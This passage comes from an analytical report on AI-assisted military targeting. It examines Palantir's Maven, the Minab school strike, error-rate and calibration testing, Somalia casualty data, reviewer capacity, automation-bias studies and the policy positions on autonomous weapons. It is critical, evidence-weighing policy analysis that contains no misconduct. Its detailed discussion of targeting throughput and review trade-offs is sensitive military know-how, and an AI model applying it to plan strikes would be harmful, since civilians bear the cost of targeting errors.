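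The case against the software is that it sped up the attack without updating the information the attack depended on. The evidence is the reported cut from hours to minutes and investigators' reported finding that staff relied too heavily on AI. This is weaker than the satellite pictures, because nobody has published what Maven displayed for this target or which checks staff dropped. The rush also had a political cause. The administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and The New Indian Express reports that talks with Iran collapsed shortly beforehand, leaving only days to assess more than 1,000 targets.

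But the deadline and the software are hard to separate. If 1% of the entries in a target list are wrong, 100 strikes will hit about one wrong place and 1,000 strikes will hit about ten. Software that makes the larger attack possible can therefore multiply the wrongful strikes by ten without adding any errors to the records. Albergotti, who rejects the idea that AI caused the strike, also warns that automation could "make deadly errors at scale". With the same target list and no Maven, the school might well have been hit anyway. But in a slower war with a shorter list, it might not have been a target on the first day, or someone might have had time to check a current image.

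Albergotti also argues that more AI would probably have prevented the disaster, because AI "would not be likely to make" this error. The school was easy to find. It had a web presence, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Software that compares satellite images over time also existed, but reviewers usually asked for that comparison only after noticing something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for it here. Reviewers who were confident in the label had little reason to ask. If the software had compared images of every target automatically, the check would not have depended on a reviewer having doubts.

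This is plausible, but nobody has shown how such a check performs on targets whose true use isn't already known. Finding a school after hearing that one was hit is much easier than screening thousands of sites in advance.

The outdated record is the best supported explanation for why the school was on the list. Overreliance on Maven may explain why nobody removed it, but that claim can't be checked without the unpublished report. Staffing probably mattered too, since officials said nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team, which had been cut from ten people to one, reviewed the site.

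### What Central Command changed

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Central Command had revised its targeting procedure. According to 72news, a Russian site relaying RIA Novosti's summary of that report, the command added open-source data to track where civilians are and made dozens of adjustments to Maven. AI will now check more data to clarify what a building is used for. Palantir has also built a tool that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how serious they were.

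Even a mediocre check of this kind would be worth having. Suppose ten of 1,000 target entries are out of date, and the software flags eight of them along with 5% of the sound ones. Only 14% of the resulting flags, about 58 in all, would be real problems. At two hours each, analysts could clear them in 116 hours, which is very little work if it prevents strikes on eight wrong buildings.

The two outdated entries that the software missed would remain, and would now appear to have been checked and found current. Some defence officials and experts privately warn that the chance of another Minab is still high. They have good reason to worry, because a search of public data can't find a clinic that has left no public trace, and an enemy could list a barracks as a school. Staff had already assumed, wrongly, that Maven would warn them about stale records. Now that it sometimes does, they have more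 reason to rely on it instead of checking the records themselves.

### What a recognition error rate leaves out

Livingstone's article discusses Minab alongside Maven's 60% test result, which fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures measure how well Maven recognises objects in images. The school was a fixed site already on a list, so the strike did not require Maven to recognise anything. Even a perfect detector would have made no difference unless someone had used it to check, on a current image, whether the building was still military.

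A system that combines recognition software with a database is subject to errors in both. Suppose the software matches buildings to the right database entry 99% of the time, and 95% of the entries are correct. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 94% of targets will have both a correct match and a correct entry, and about 60 of every 1,000 will have at least one error. Halving the software's error rate would reduce the 60 only to about 55.

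An ordinary test could miss the larger problem. If testers take their ground truth from the target database, they will mark a program correct for labeling the Minab building "IRGC facility" and wrong for labeling it "school".

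## Measuring error rates before and after use

The target database at Minab was not a reliable ground truth, and an error rate also depends on other things. A system correctly described as "95% accurate" could be very good or dangerous, and a reader needs at least six facts about the test to tell which.

### What an error rate has to state

| What to state | Example for a launcher detector | Why it matters |
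|---|---|---|
| Task | Finding launchers, without establishing whose they are | Detection is much easier than identification |
| Population | Vehicles on rural roads, 10% of them launchers | Precision falls where launchers are rarer |
| Threshold | A score of 0.80 | A lower threshold finds more launchers and more lorries |
| Conditions | Daylight, no snow, no decoys | Recall can collapse in other conditions |
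| Ground truth | Staff inspected every vehicle on the ground | An outdated record can turn a mistake into a success |
| Scope | The software alone | An operator, a tracker and a missile all change the result |

The published figures for real systems, such as Maven's 60% and Lavender's 10%, leave out much of this.

Scope is easy to overlook because one detector can have several correct error rates, depending on which stages the test covers. In the earlier example of 100 vehicles, eight of the 17 flagged were launchers, a precision of 47%. Suppose an operator then rejects six of the nine false alarms and mistakenly rejects one launcher. Seven of the ten remaining vehicles are launchers, so precision rises to 70%. If the tracking software then swaps one approved vehicle in ten for a passing lorry before the missile arrives, about 63% of the strikes will hit a launcher. This last figure matters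 most to the people on the road and is the hardest to measure, because the test has to include the tracking, the approval and the attack.

### Checking whether 90% means 90%

Testers measure calibration by running the software on labelled images, grouping its detections by score, and counting how many in each group were right. The results for 1,000 detections might look like this, with invented numbers:

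| Average score in the group | Detections | Really launchers | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 96 | 48% |
| 65% | 200 | 112 | 56% |
| 75% | 200 | 126 | 63% |
| 85% | 200 | 138 | 69% |
| 95% | 200 | 152 | 76% |

This software is overconfident, and more so at higher scores. The gaps between score and actual accuracy are 7, 9, 12, 16 and 19 points. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of detections in each group, is 12.6 points. For a commander who attacks only at 95%, the 19-point gap would matter much more than the average.

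The groups have to be large enough to keep chance errors small. With 200 detections, the 76% in the bottom row is typically off by about three points, so chance can't explain a gap of 19 points. With 20 detections, it would typically be off by nearly ten.

Engineers can fix the scores fairly easily, without changing the network, by adding a step that converts each score to the share measured in the test, so that 95% becomes 76%. The correction works only while launchers are as common as they were in the test. If they were a tenth as common relative to everything else, only about 24% of the detections in the top group would be launchers.

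Good calibration on average can also hide a serious fault. Suppose detections with a score of 90% are right 98% of the time in desert images and 50% of the time in snow. If five-sixths of these detections come from desert images, the overall figure is exactly 90%. The software would pass the test even though half of these detections in snow would be wrong. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that software is useful. If 10% of the vehicles on a road were launchers, a program that gave every vehicle a score of 10% would be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish launchers from other vehicles.

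The same method works on people. If officers wrote down how confident they were in the target's identity, as a percentage, before each strike, and someone later established what the target was, an army could find out how often its officers were right when they had "reasonable certainty."

### Proving that a failure is rare

A clean test record can look more reassuring than it is. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake with probability p on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a mistake is (1 - p)^n. Testers usually ask how high p could be before a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of happening:

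(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 - p) = -3.0, and when p is small, ln(1 - p) is almost exactly -p. So the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, testers can rule out failure rates above 1 in 100 at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if one fails.

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. Over the 13,000 targets of the Iran campaign, a system with that rate would have picked the wrong target about 13 times.

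The calculation also assumes that each trial is independent of the others, and trials of military software rarely are. If testers fly 100 sorties and film 30 vehicles on each, they have 3,000 trials, but the 30 vehicles on one sortie share the same light, weather and camera angle. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m - 1)r

where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With m = 30 and r = 0.2, the divisor is 6.8. The 3,000 trials are worth about 440 independent ones, enough to rule out only rates above about 1 in 150.

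Errors are probably more correlated in war. Every drone may carry the same copy of the network, so a decoy that fools one will fool them all. Hundreds of targets may depend on one database that nobody has updated. Petrov's five false warnings likewise came from a single failure. Such errors cluster, so an army can go months without a mistake and then make 50 in a day.

Retraining weakens the test record too, because 3,000 trials of one version without a failure are evidence about the next version only if the two behave alike. Testers can also make a record unreliable by fixing each failure and rerunning only the cases that failed. The record will then show no failures, but the software may have learned only those cases, and testers need new cases to find out.

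### Scarlet Dragon: 20 people instead of 2,000

The best-known evidence gathered before Maven's use in Iran comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024. CSIS quotes an assessment that the corps, using the Maven Smart System and roughly 20 people, could match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff to draw on. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the team of 20 had exceeded the older cell's performance, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

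This is good evidence that Maven saves a great deal of labour. The ratio of 100 to 1 is less certain, because the 2,000 may include people who spent only part of their time on urgent targets, and staff in an exercise avoid many of the difficulties of an invasion. But even a ratio of 10 to 1 would be a very large saving.

None of this is evidence about accuracy, because a cell that made twice as many mistakes could have matched the Iraq cell on speed and output. Whitworth also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, counting both the targets it chose and those it dismissed. If a team of 20 had to check them all, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. At an error rate of 1%, ten decisions an hour would be wrong.

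An exercise is also one of the few settings where accuracy would be easy to measure. The organisers put the targets on the range, so they know what each one is and can count every miss and false alarm. They could also add civilian vehicles, such as school buses and farm lorries, at very little cost. The corps may well have kept such a count, but the published assessment covers only speed and staffing.

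### What the Pentagon asks for before buying

A programme office is more likely to measure something if its rules require a document about it. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) of Purdue University looked for such requirements in the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying custom software. They invented two programmes, one buying an AI system and the other ordinary software, and followed each one step by step through the planning phase, in which an office has to write a test strategy, a cybersecurity strategy and several other plans. At each step they asked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for what an AI system needs.

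The rules covered cybersecurity and delivering software in small pieces well. They gave weak or no guidance on where training data comes from, how to trace a model's versions, what should trigger retraining, and what to do when performance drifts. Controls for human oversight are mostly in supplementary documents, some of them only advisory, and offices have to work out for themselves how to apply the controls. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate AI branch of the pathway and changes to the documents every office already has to write.

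Their scenarios test the rules rather than the people who follow them, so a careful office could still find the supplementary guidance and test its system very well. The ratings are also two people's judgements of documents they collected in November 2025. Still, the gaps they list include most of what an office would need in order to notice that an error rate was out of date.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for independent testing and reports to Congress every year. The public edition of that report leaves out details in the restricted one, and the office does not appear to have published a recall or false-alarm rate for Maven. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using contractors, which he said would save more than $300 million a year. He argued that some of its work duplicated tests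 by the individual services. That may be true, but the services also buy these weapons and are under orders to field them quickly.

### Somalia before and after Maven

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), from Airwars and The Intercept, is the most direct attempt to measure Maven's effect in use. It compares the two years before Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after, using Airwars' records of alleged American strikes, which draw largely on local reports. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures. The last row of the table is calculated by simple division.

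| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, while strikes more than doubled. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

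The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The rates of one in seven and one in five correspond to about nine of 64 strikes and 31 of 153. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be chance, and Maven could have contributed to it, since the project was meant to find more targets faster.

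But in March 2017, The Intercept (2020) reported, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. Bot Mutiny adds that officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and that the military made more use of private contractors. Shabibi's article also names these factors and does not claim that Maven caused the rise. US Africa Command's count of strikes more than doubled between 2016 and 2017, and Maven was in Somalia only for the last few weeks of that period.

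The Intercept (2025) reports that civilian casualty counts also rose in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen after Trump relaxed the rules. If counts rose where Maven was absent, the relaxed rules are the better explanation. Iraq and Syria can't be used to test this because, according to Shabibi, Maven was introduced there in December 2017 too.

Maven's arrival is also a poor measure of its use. Manson reported that analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first models. Suppose Maven helped with 15 of the 153 strikes, and the other 138 harmed civilians at the old rate of one in seven. Those 138 would account for about 20 of the 31 harmful strikes. The remaining 11 would have to come from Maven's 15 strikes, which is implausible even if the software was bad. If Maven helped with most of the strikes, a much smaller effect per strike would be enough to explain the total.

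Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. If the project went to Somalia partly because commanders there had more freedom, Maven and loose control would have appeared together even if the software had no effect.

The dates of the strikes could help show whether the looser rules or Maven raised the share of harmful strikes. Between March and December 2017, US forces had the looser rules but not Maven. If the share jumped in those nine months, the rules are the likelier cause, whereas a rise only afterwards would strengthen the case against Maven. Shabibi's comparison puts those months in the "before" column along with the earlier ones. Separating them would improve the comparison, though they may include too few strikes to give a clear answer.

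### Counting strikes and deaths

Any such comparison depends on Airwars' records, and the US military disputes most of what they contain. An archived copy of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* covers the campaign from 2007 to 2025 and estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths, counting only incidents with fair reporting or US confirmation. US forces had confirmed five. With only five deaths in 18 years, an analyst using the official number could hardly detect any change.

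Shabibi's two periods add up to at least 104 deaths in four years, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 for the entire campaign. He must have included incidents with weaker reporting, or worked from records that Airwars later revised. The comparison could still be valid, but if weaker reports were more common in one period than in the other, differences in reporting could explain part of the increase.

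Airwars counts strikes that might be American even when nobody has admitted them, because the United States has sometimes presented its covert strikes as the work of others. As a result, the count may include strikes by other forces, according to an analysis carried by the Somali news site Hiiraan Online. Kenyan aircraft, for instance, have also bombed targets in Somalia.

Even the number of strikes depends on how they are counted. New America's *How Many Strikes Has AFRICOM Declared in Somalia in 2025?* explains that Africa Command has traditionally counted one strike per target, however many bombs it takes. The command would record an attack on two vehicles as two strikes, but a reporter might describe it as one. If that attack killed a passer-by, the harm rate would be 50% by the command's count and 100% by the reporter's.

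An investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism used Airwars data on 884 air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia. According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, the investigation linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and to the time of day, and found that night attacks caused the most. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, said that a target is easier to find at home at night, when the family is there too. A fair study of AI would therefore have to compare night strikes with other night strikes.

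### The claim that AI makes strikes more precise

Asked about the Somalia findings, a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". CSIS argues more specifically that, because people can task the Maven Smart System and validate the AI's labels, it can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

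Software that marks every person near a target could plausibly catch a child whom busy analysts have missed, as the analysts in Kabul did. It might also give people more time for difficult cases, if commanders didn't use the time saved to attack more targets. But having a button to check a label doesn't show that people check it well, and neither Palantir nor CSIS gives figures for errors or civilian harm with and without Maven.

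Evidence of a benefit is unlikely to come from the early models. According to Bot Mutiny's account of Manson's book, their detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, since Maven's developers first trained them on footage from there. Today's software is much better, and a measured benefit would not be surprising. Shabibi's finding of "no evidence" that Maven reduced harm covers the first two years and does not show that the current version increases harm.

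### No record of which strikes used AI

The Pentagon could settle much of this by comparing strikes that used AI with similar strikes that didn't, but it may not have the necessary records.

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. A strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of Central Command, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify the targets.

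When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson for the command first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Both statements can be true, although Airwars treats them as an apparent contradiction. If nobody records when AI contributes to a strike, the file will contain no indication of it whether or not AI was used, so the first statement is not evidence either way. Al-Rawi may be the first civilian whom a military has admitted killing in a strike that used AI, or AI may have played no part in his death.

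Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. Shabibi says the number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified. A classified total would mean that somebody has counted the strikes, which is hard to reconcile with his phrase "no way of knowing", unless he means only that the Pentagon has not disclosed the number.

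Keeping the record should not be difficult. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with it. Somebody would have to copy that disclosure, the software version and the score into the file for each strike.

Outsiders now have less information about US strikes in Somalia than they did in 2017. Africa Command has counted at least 104 strikes there in 2026, a record, but it stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

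### Three people for 378 uses

Within the Pentagon, guidance on testing and monitoring AI falls largely to the Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and AI Office. The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which summarises an October report from the GAO. That report, *Artificial Intelligence*, counts 378 uses of AI across the department in February. The services and agencies test the systems themselves, but with 126 uses per staff member, the division can't give their testing teams much help.

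In 2022 the Pentagon set itself 64 tasks on responsible AI, and 29 were incomplete in April 2026. The council that brings the services together on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reports that officials blamed other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI, and said they were unlikely to fill vacant posts while the office was being reorganised.

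KJZZ reports that in the GAO's survey of ten AI projects, six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions.

The Pentagon agreed to define the council's responsibilities and address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October. The GAO has also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations on AI. One of these, to fully define and identify its AI workforce, was still open at the GAO's last update.

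The department's January 2026 strategy calls for metrics that assess what a new AI system contributes to the mission. The number of targets processed per hour would meet that requirement as well as an error rate would, and it is far easier to collect. Hegseth said in the same month that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about some systems, such as a tool for scheduling cargo, but nobody can compare those risks for a system that recommends targets without an estimate of how often it is wrong.

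## Human oversight: what it catches and what rules require

Officials who can't say how often a targeting system is wrong often point out that a person makes the final decision. The protection this gives depends on the share of mistakes the person catches, which no army appears to have published. That share will vary with the kind of decision the person makes and what information they have besides the machine's answer.

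### Approving, supervising and setting limits

With strike-by-strike approval, often called having a human "in the loop", a person must approve each target before it is attacked. Officers who order strikes through Maven work this way. If the officer is distracted, no strike happens, and a target such as a launcher can escape.

With supervision, or a human "on the loop", the machine selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Some ships' guns can defend against incoming missiles this way, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. If the operator is distracted, the attack goes ahead. The operator's work also grows with the number of weapons. If a drone takes 30 seconds to reach a target it has picked, its operator has 30 seconds to check that target, but only three seconds for each if ten drones pick targets at the same moment.

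A commander can also set limits in advance on where, when and against what a weapon may attack. Nobody then sees the individual target before impact, as with the Harpy. Tight limits can prevent many mistakes even with such weapons, which people describe as having a human "out of the loop". Suppose a civilian vehicle that the weapon would mistake for a launcher enters the area once every ten hours on average. Limiting the search to half an hour instead of ten hours reduces the chance of meeting one from about 63% to about 5%.

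### What a reviewer needs

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe what makes human oversight of AI effective in fields such as medicine. They say an overseer has to understand when something is wrong and be able to change it. They also warn that a badly designed system gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control. To meet their conditions, someone reviewing targets needs time, independent information, competence and the authority to refuse.

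To catch a machine's error, a reviewer needs evidence that could contradict its output. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target might not have been helped much by more time with the same phone records. At Minab, people reviewed the building several times and left the old label in place. The commanders preparing to board the Chinese ship had no obvious reason to ask where the claim in their report came from, because the report looked like any other.

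Competence includes knowing how the software tends to fail. An officer who knows that a detector confuses snow-covered buses with launchers will check a reported launcher for windows. A software update can make that knowledge out of date, which is one more reason to re-test.

Officers' formal authority to refuse a target can be weak in practice. If approving a target takes one click and refusing it requires a written explanation to a superior who needs more targets, officers will probably refuse less often, regardless of the quality of the targets.

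Even a good reviewer sees only one target at a time, so Gaube and colleagues want other people to watch the system over days or weeks. A weekly count might reveal, for example, that a new version flags three times as many buses as the old one, which no reviewer could tell from a single approval.

### How much checking an army can do

At 20 seconds per target, one officer can review 1,000 targets in 5.6 hours, within a single shift. At 30 minutes per target, the review takes 500 person-hours, or ten hours of work by 50 people.

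Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong. If reviewers catch half of them, 50 remain. Reviewers also reject some correct targets by mistake. If they reject one in ten of the 900 correct targets, the approved list has 860 targets, and about 6% of them are wrong, compared with 10% before the review. But if the army uses the software's speed to double the list to 2,000 targets, with the same error rates, 100 wrong targets will get through, as many as were in the original list before review.

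A second reviewer who catches half of what the first missed would reduce the 50 to 25. But if both reviewers work from the same file, the second will tend to miss the same things, and the number may stay close to 50.

An army could also give more review time to the targets its software marks as doubtful. Suppose the software marks 100 of the 1,000 targets, and these include 60 of the 100 mistakes. Staff spend 30 minutes on each doubtful target and 20 seconds on each of the others, for a total of 55 hours. If a 30-minute review catches 80% of mistakes and a 20-second review catches 10%, staff find 52 mistakes. Reviewing every target for 30 minutes would find 80 but take about nine times as long.

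The software assigned high confidence to most of the mistakes that remain. The Minab school would probably have been one of them, because confidence in its military label stayed high throughout the review.

An army can measure the share of wrong targets that its reviewers catch. Airports test their screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary luggage. An army could similarly put targets it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' queue, provided it had a foolproof way of removing them before an attack. If reviewers caught 50 out of 100, their true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. The test might also keep reviewers alert, since real mistakes can be so rare that a reviewer goes weeks without seeing one.

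### Experiments on following advice

Reviewers with automation bias tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, so they approve wrong targets. Those with algorithm aversion tend to reject the output even when it is the better guide, and so they dismiss good warnings.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures. They then identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, a "team member" offered an opinion, and respondents could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and either extensively tested or still in training. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

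In Horowitz and Kahn's study, respondents changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from an AI, the estimated switching rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, and that people become more careful as they learn more. Respondents switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human, but when the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human.

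The drop to 16% depends on a small group. The average respondent scored 0.23 on a 0-to-1 index of AI background, and only 25 of about 9,000 people got both knowledge questions completely right. Switching is also a poor measure of bias in this experiment, because the advice was right about half the time and a person who switched might have been correcting a mistake. Respondents got only 53% of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, so listening to someone else was sensible.

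Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the main text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| The same, according to the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
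| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier AI rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of the easier AI rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper has two sets of switching rates, with no explanation of why, but the cadets switched much less often than the public in both. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, switching in 8.5% of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in training, while the public's rate hardly changed.

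The 9.0% and 3.9% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The 18.2% and 8.3% are better measures of how people respond to wrong advice. On either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice, which is the study's best result.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less convincing. They seem to include every round with AI advice, although the paper describes keeping only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. If 702 people each answered five easier pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, there would be 1,560 rounds with advice. The paper analyses 1,592, but because the advice was random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of the rounds. If every round was included, a cadet who identified the aircraft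 correctly, received the same answer from the AI, and didn't switch would count as having rejected correct advice. Many of the 229 "rejections" by cadets may be of this kind. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people who didn't switch may simply have been confident in their first answer.

Both experiments also leave out much of what makes reviewing targets difficult. The West Point test took about 12 minutes, earned the cadets a tiny amount of course credit, and had no consequences for anyone. It couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Respondents gave their own answer before hearing the advice, whereas an officer using Maven sees a box already labelled "launcher". Forming an opinion first may make people harder to mislead, in which case the experiments understate the problem.

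The study also differs from real use because its advice was random, while real systems are usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The Maven user who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" had started as a sceptic, and a cadet who is careful for ten pictures could also become careless after six months of good recommendations.

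### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. In late March, a Patriot crew near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the signal that should have identified it as friendly did not get through. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. In early April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that had appeared to be a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures, made worse by an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

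Allied aircraft so outnumbered Iraqi missiles that everyone should have been suspicious when the system classified something as a missile. A Pentagon science panel later counted about 41,000 allied flights and nine Iraqi ballistic-missile attacks. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low chance of mistaking one for a missile was likely to produce a disaster eventually. A person in the Patriot crew decided to fire on the Tornado, but had almost nothing to go on except the machine's classification.

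The usual example of the opposite error, rejecting a correct output, is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by the American cruiser *Vincennes* on 3 July 1988. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

The Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that claim. It found that Aegis worked as designed and recorded the flight correctly. The aircraft was climbing, and its transponder was sending a code that civilian aircraft use. But Aegis didn't label it an airliner. It supplied height, speed and transponder readings, which the crew had to interpret.

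The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking aircraft while the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. One operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably picked it up from another aircraft at the airfield the airliner had left, where his equipment was still pointed. Others wrongly reported that the plane was descending towards the ship. The investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack, and concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

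The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data and passed on the misreading. This is a strong example of people doing worse than their instruments, but it is weak evidence of algorithm aversion because there was no machine identification for the crew to reject. A rule requiring a human to approve every attack would have made no difference, since the captain approved this one.

### What the main positions require

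The January 2023 text of the American Directive 3000.09 says that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed level. American diplomats have argued that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a commander can exercise judgement when deciding to launch a weapon, without approving each target. American policy doesn't require a human in the loop for every strike, although many people believe it does. The directive does require an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or request further instructions.

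The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy puts more weight on speed, and Hegseth expressed the view that same month that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment. A strategy like this can change how much review counts as "appropriate" in practice, even if the directive's wording stays the same.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding rules. In a statement to UN experts, the ICRC (2024) called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict all others. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that users of such weapons probably won't know who or what they will hit, or when and where. Its proposed restrictions on other autonomous weapons include limits on target types and on how long and over what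 area the weapons may operate. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine decide that a person should die, an objection that greater accuracy does not answer.

Other critics think human approval is too weak a safeguard. Legal scholars such as Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, whom Kahn and colleagues cite, warn that software can turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients of its output. The officer's signature then makes an attack look more carefully considered than it was. These critics tend to want better testing and a slower pace of attack, because another signature won't help if the signer can't detect the error.

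The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known opposing argument. A robot doesn't fear for its life, so it can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. He argues that if machines could protect civilians better than soldiers do, refusing to use them would lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose officers working alone choose the wrong target in 10% of strikes, and officers with good software do so in 5%. Over 1,000 strikes, an army that refuses the software would hit 50 more wrong targets. The argument is sound if someone has measured both rates and the number of strikes stays the same.

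Three concrete cases show where these positions conflict.

| | A weapon like the Harpy that hunts radars | A drone that selects people by itself | An officer who approves software's suggestions in 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Possible after senior review | Possible after senior review | Outside its scope |
| ICRC | Allowed within strict limits | Banned | Outside the proposed ban |
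| Critics of human approval | Depends on testing and limits | Depends on testing and limits, if allowed at all | The main worry |
| Arkin's argument | Use it if civilians are safer | Use it if civilians are safer | Use the software if civilians are safer |

The American and Red Cross positions both limit where and for how long a weapon may search, so they have more in common than the public argument suggests. They differ over drones that select people as targets. If a test proved that such a drone made half as many mistakes as soldiers do, Arkin's argument would favour using it and the directive would allow officials to approve it. The ICRC would still want it banned, so no measurement can settle the disagreement. The two positions also differ on who may change the rules. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive or waive the senior review, while a treaty would bind a government that had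 joined it even when the rule became inconvenient.

Much of the disagreement between Arkin and the critics of human approval is about facts. An army could measure how often the software alone, the officers alone, and the two together choose the wrong target. Human approval is worth a great deal if officers catch half of the software's mistakes, but the critics are right if officers catch only 2%.

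Lavender and Maven recommend targets for a person to approve, so neither the American directive nor a ban on autonomous weapons would cover them. The general laws of war still apply, including the duty to verify targets, but they don't specify how long a reviewer should spend on each target.

### The UN talks through November 2026

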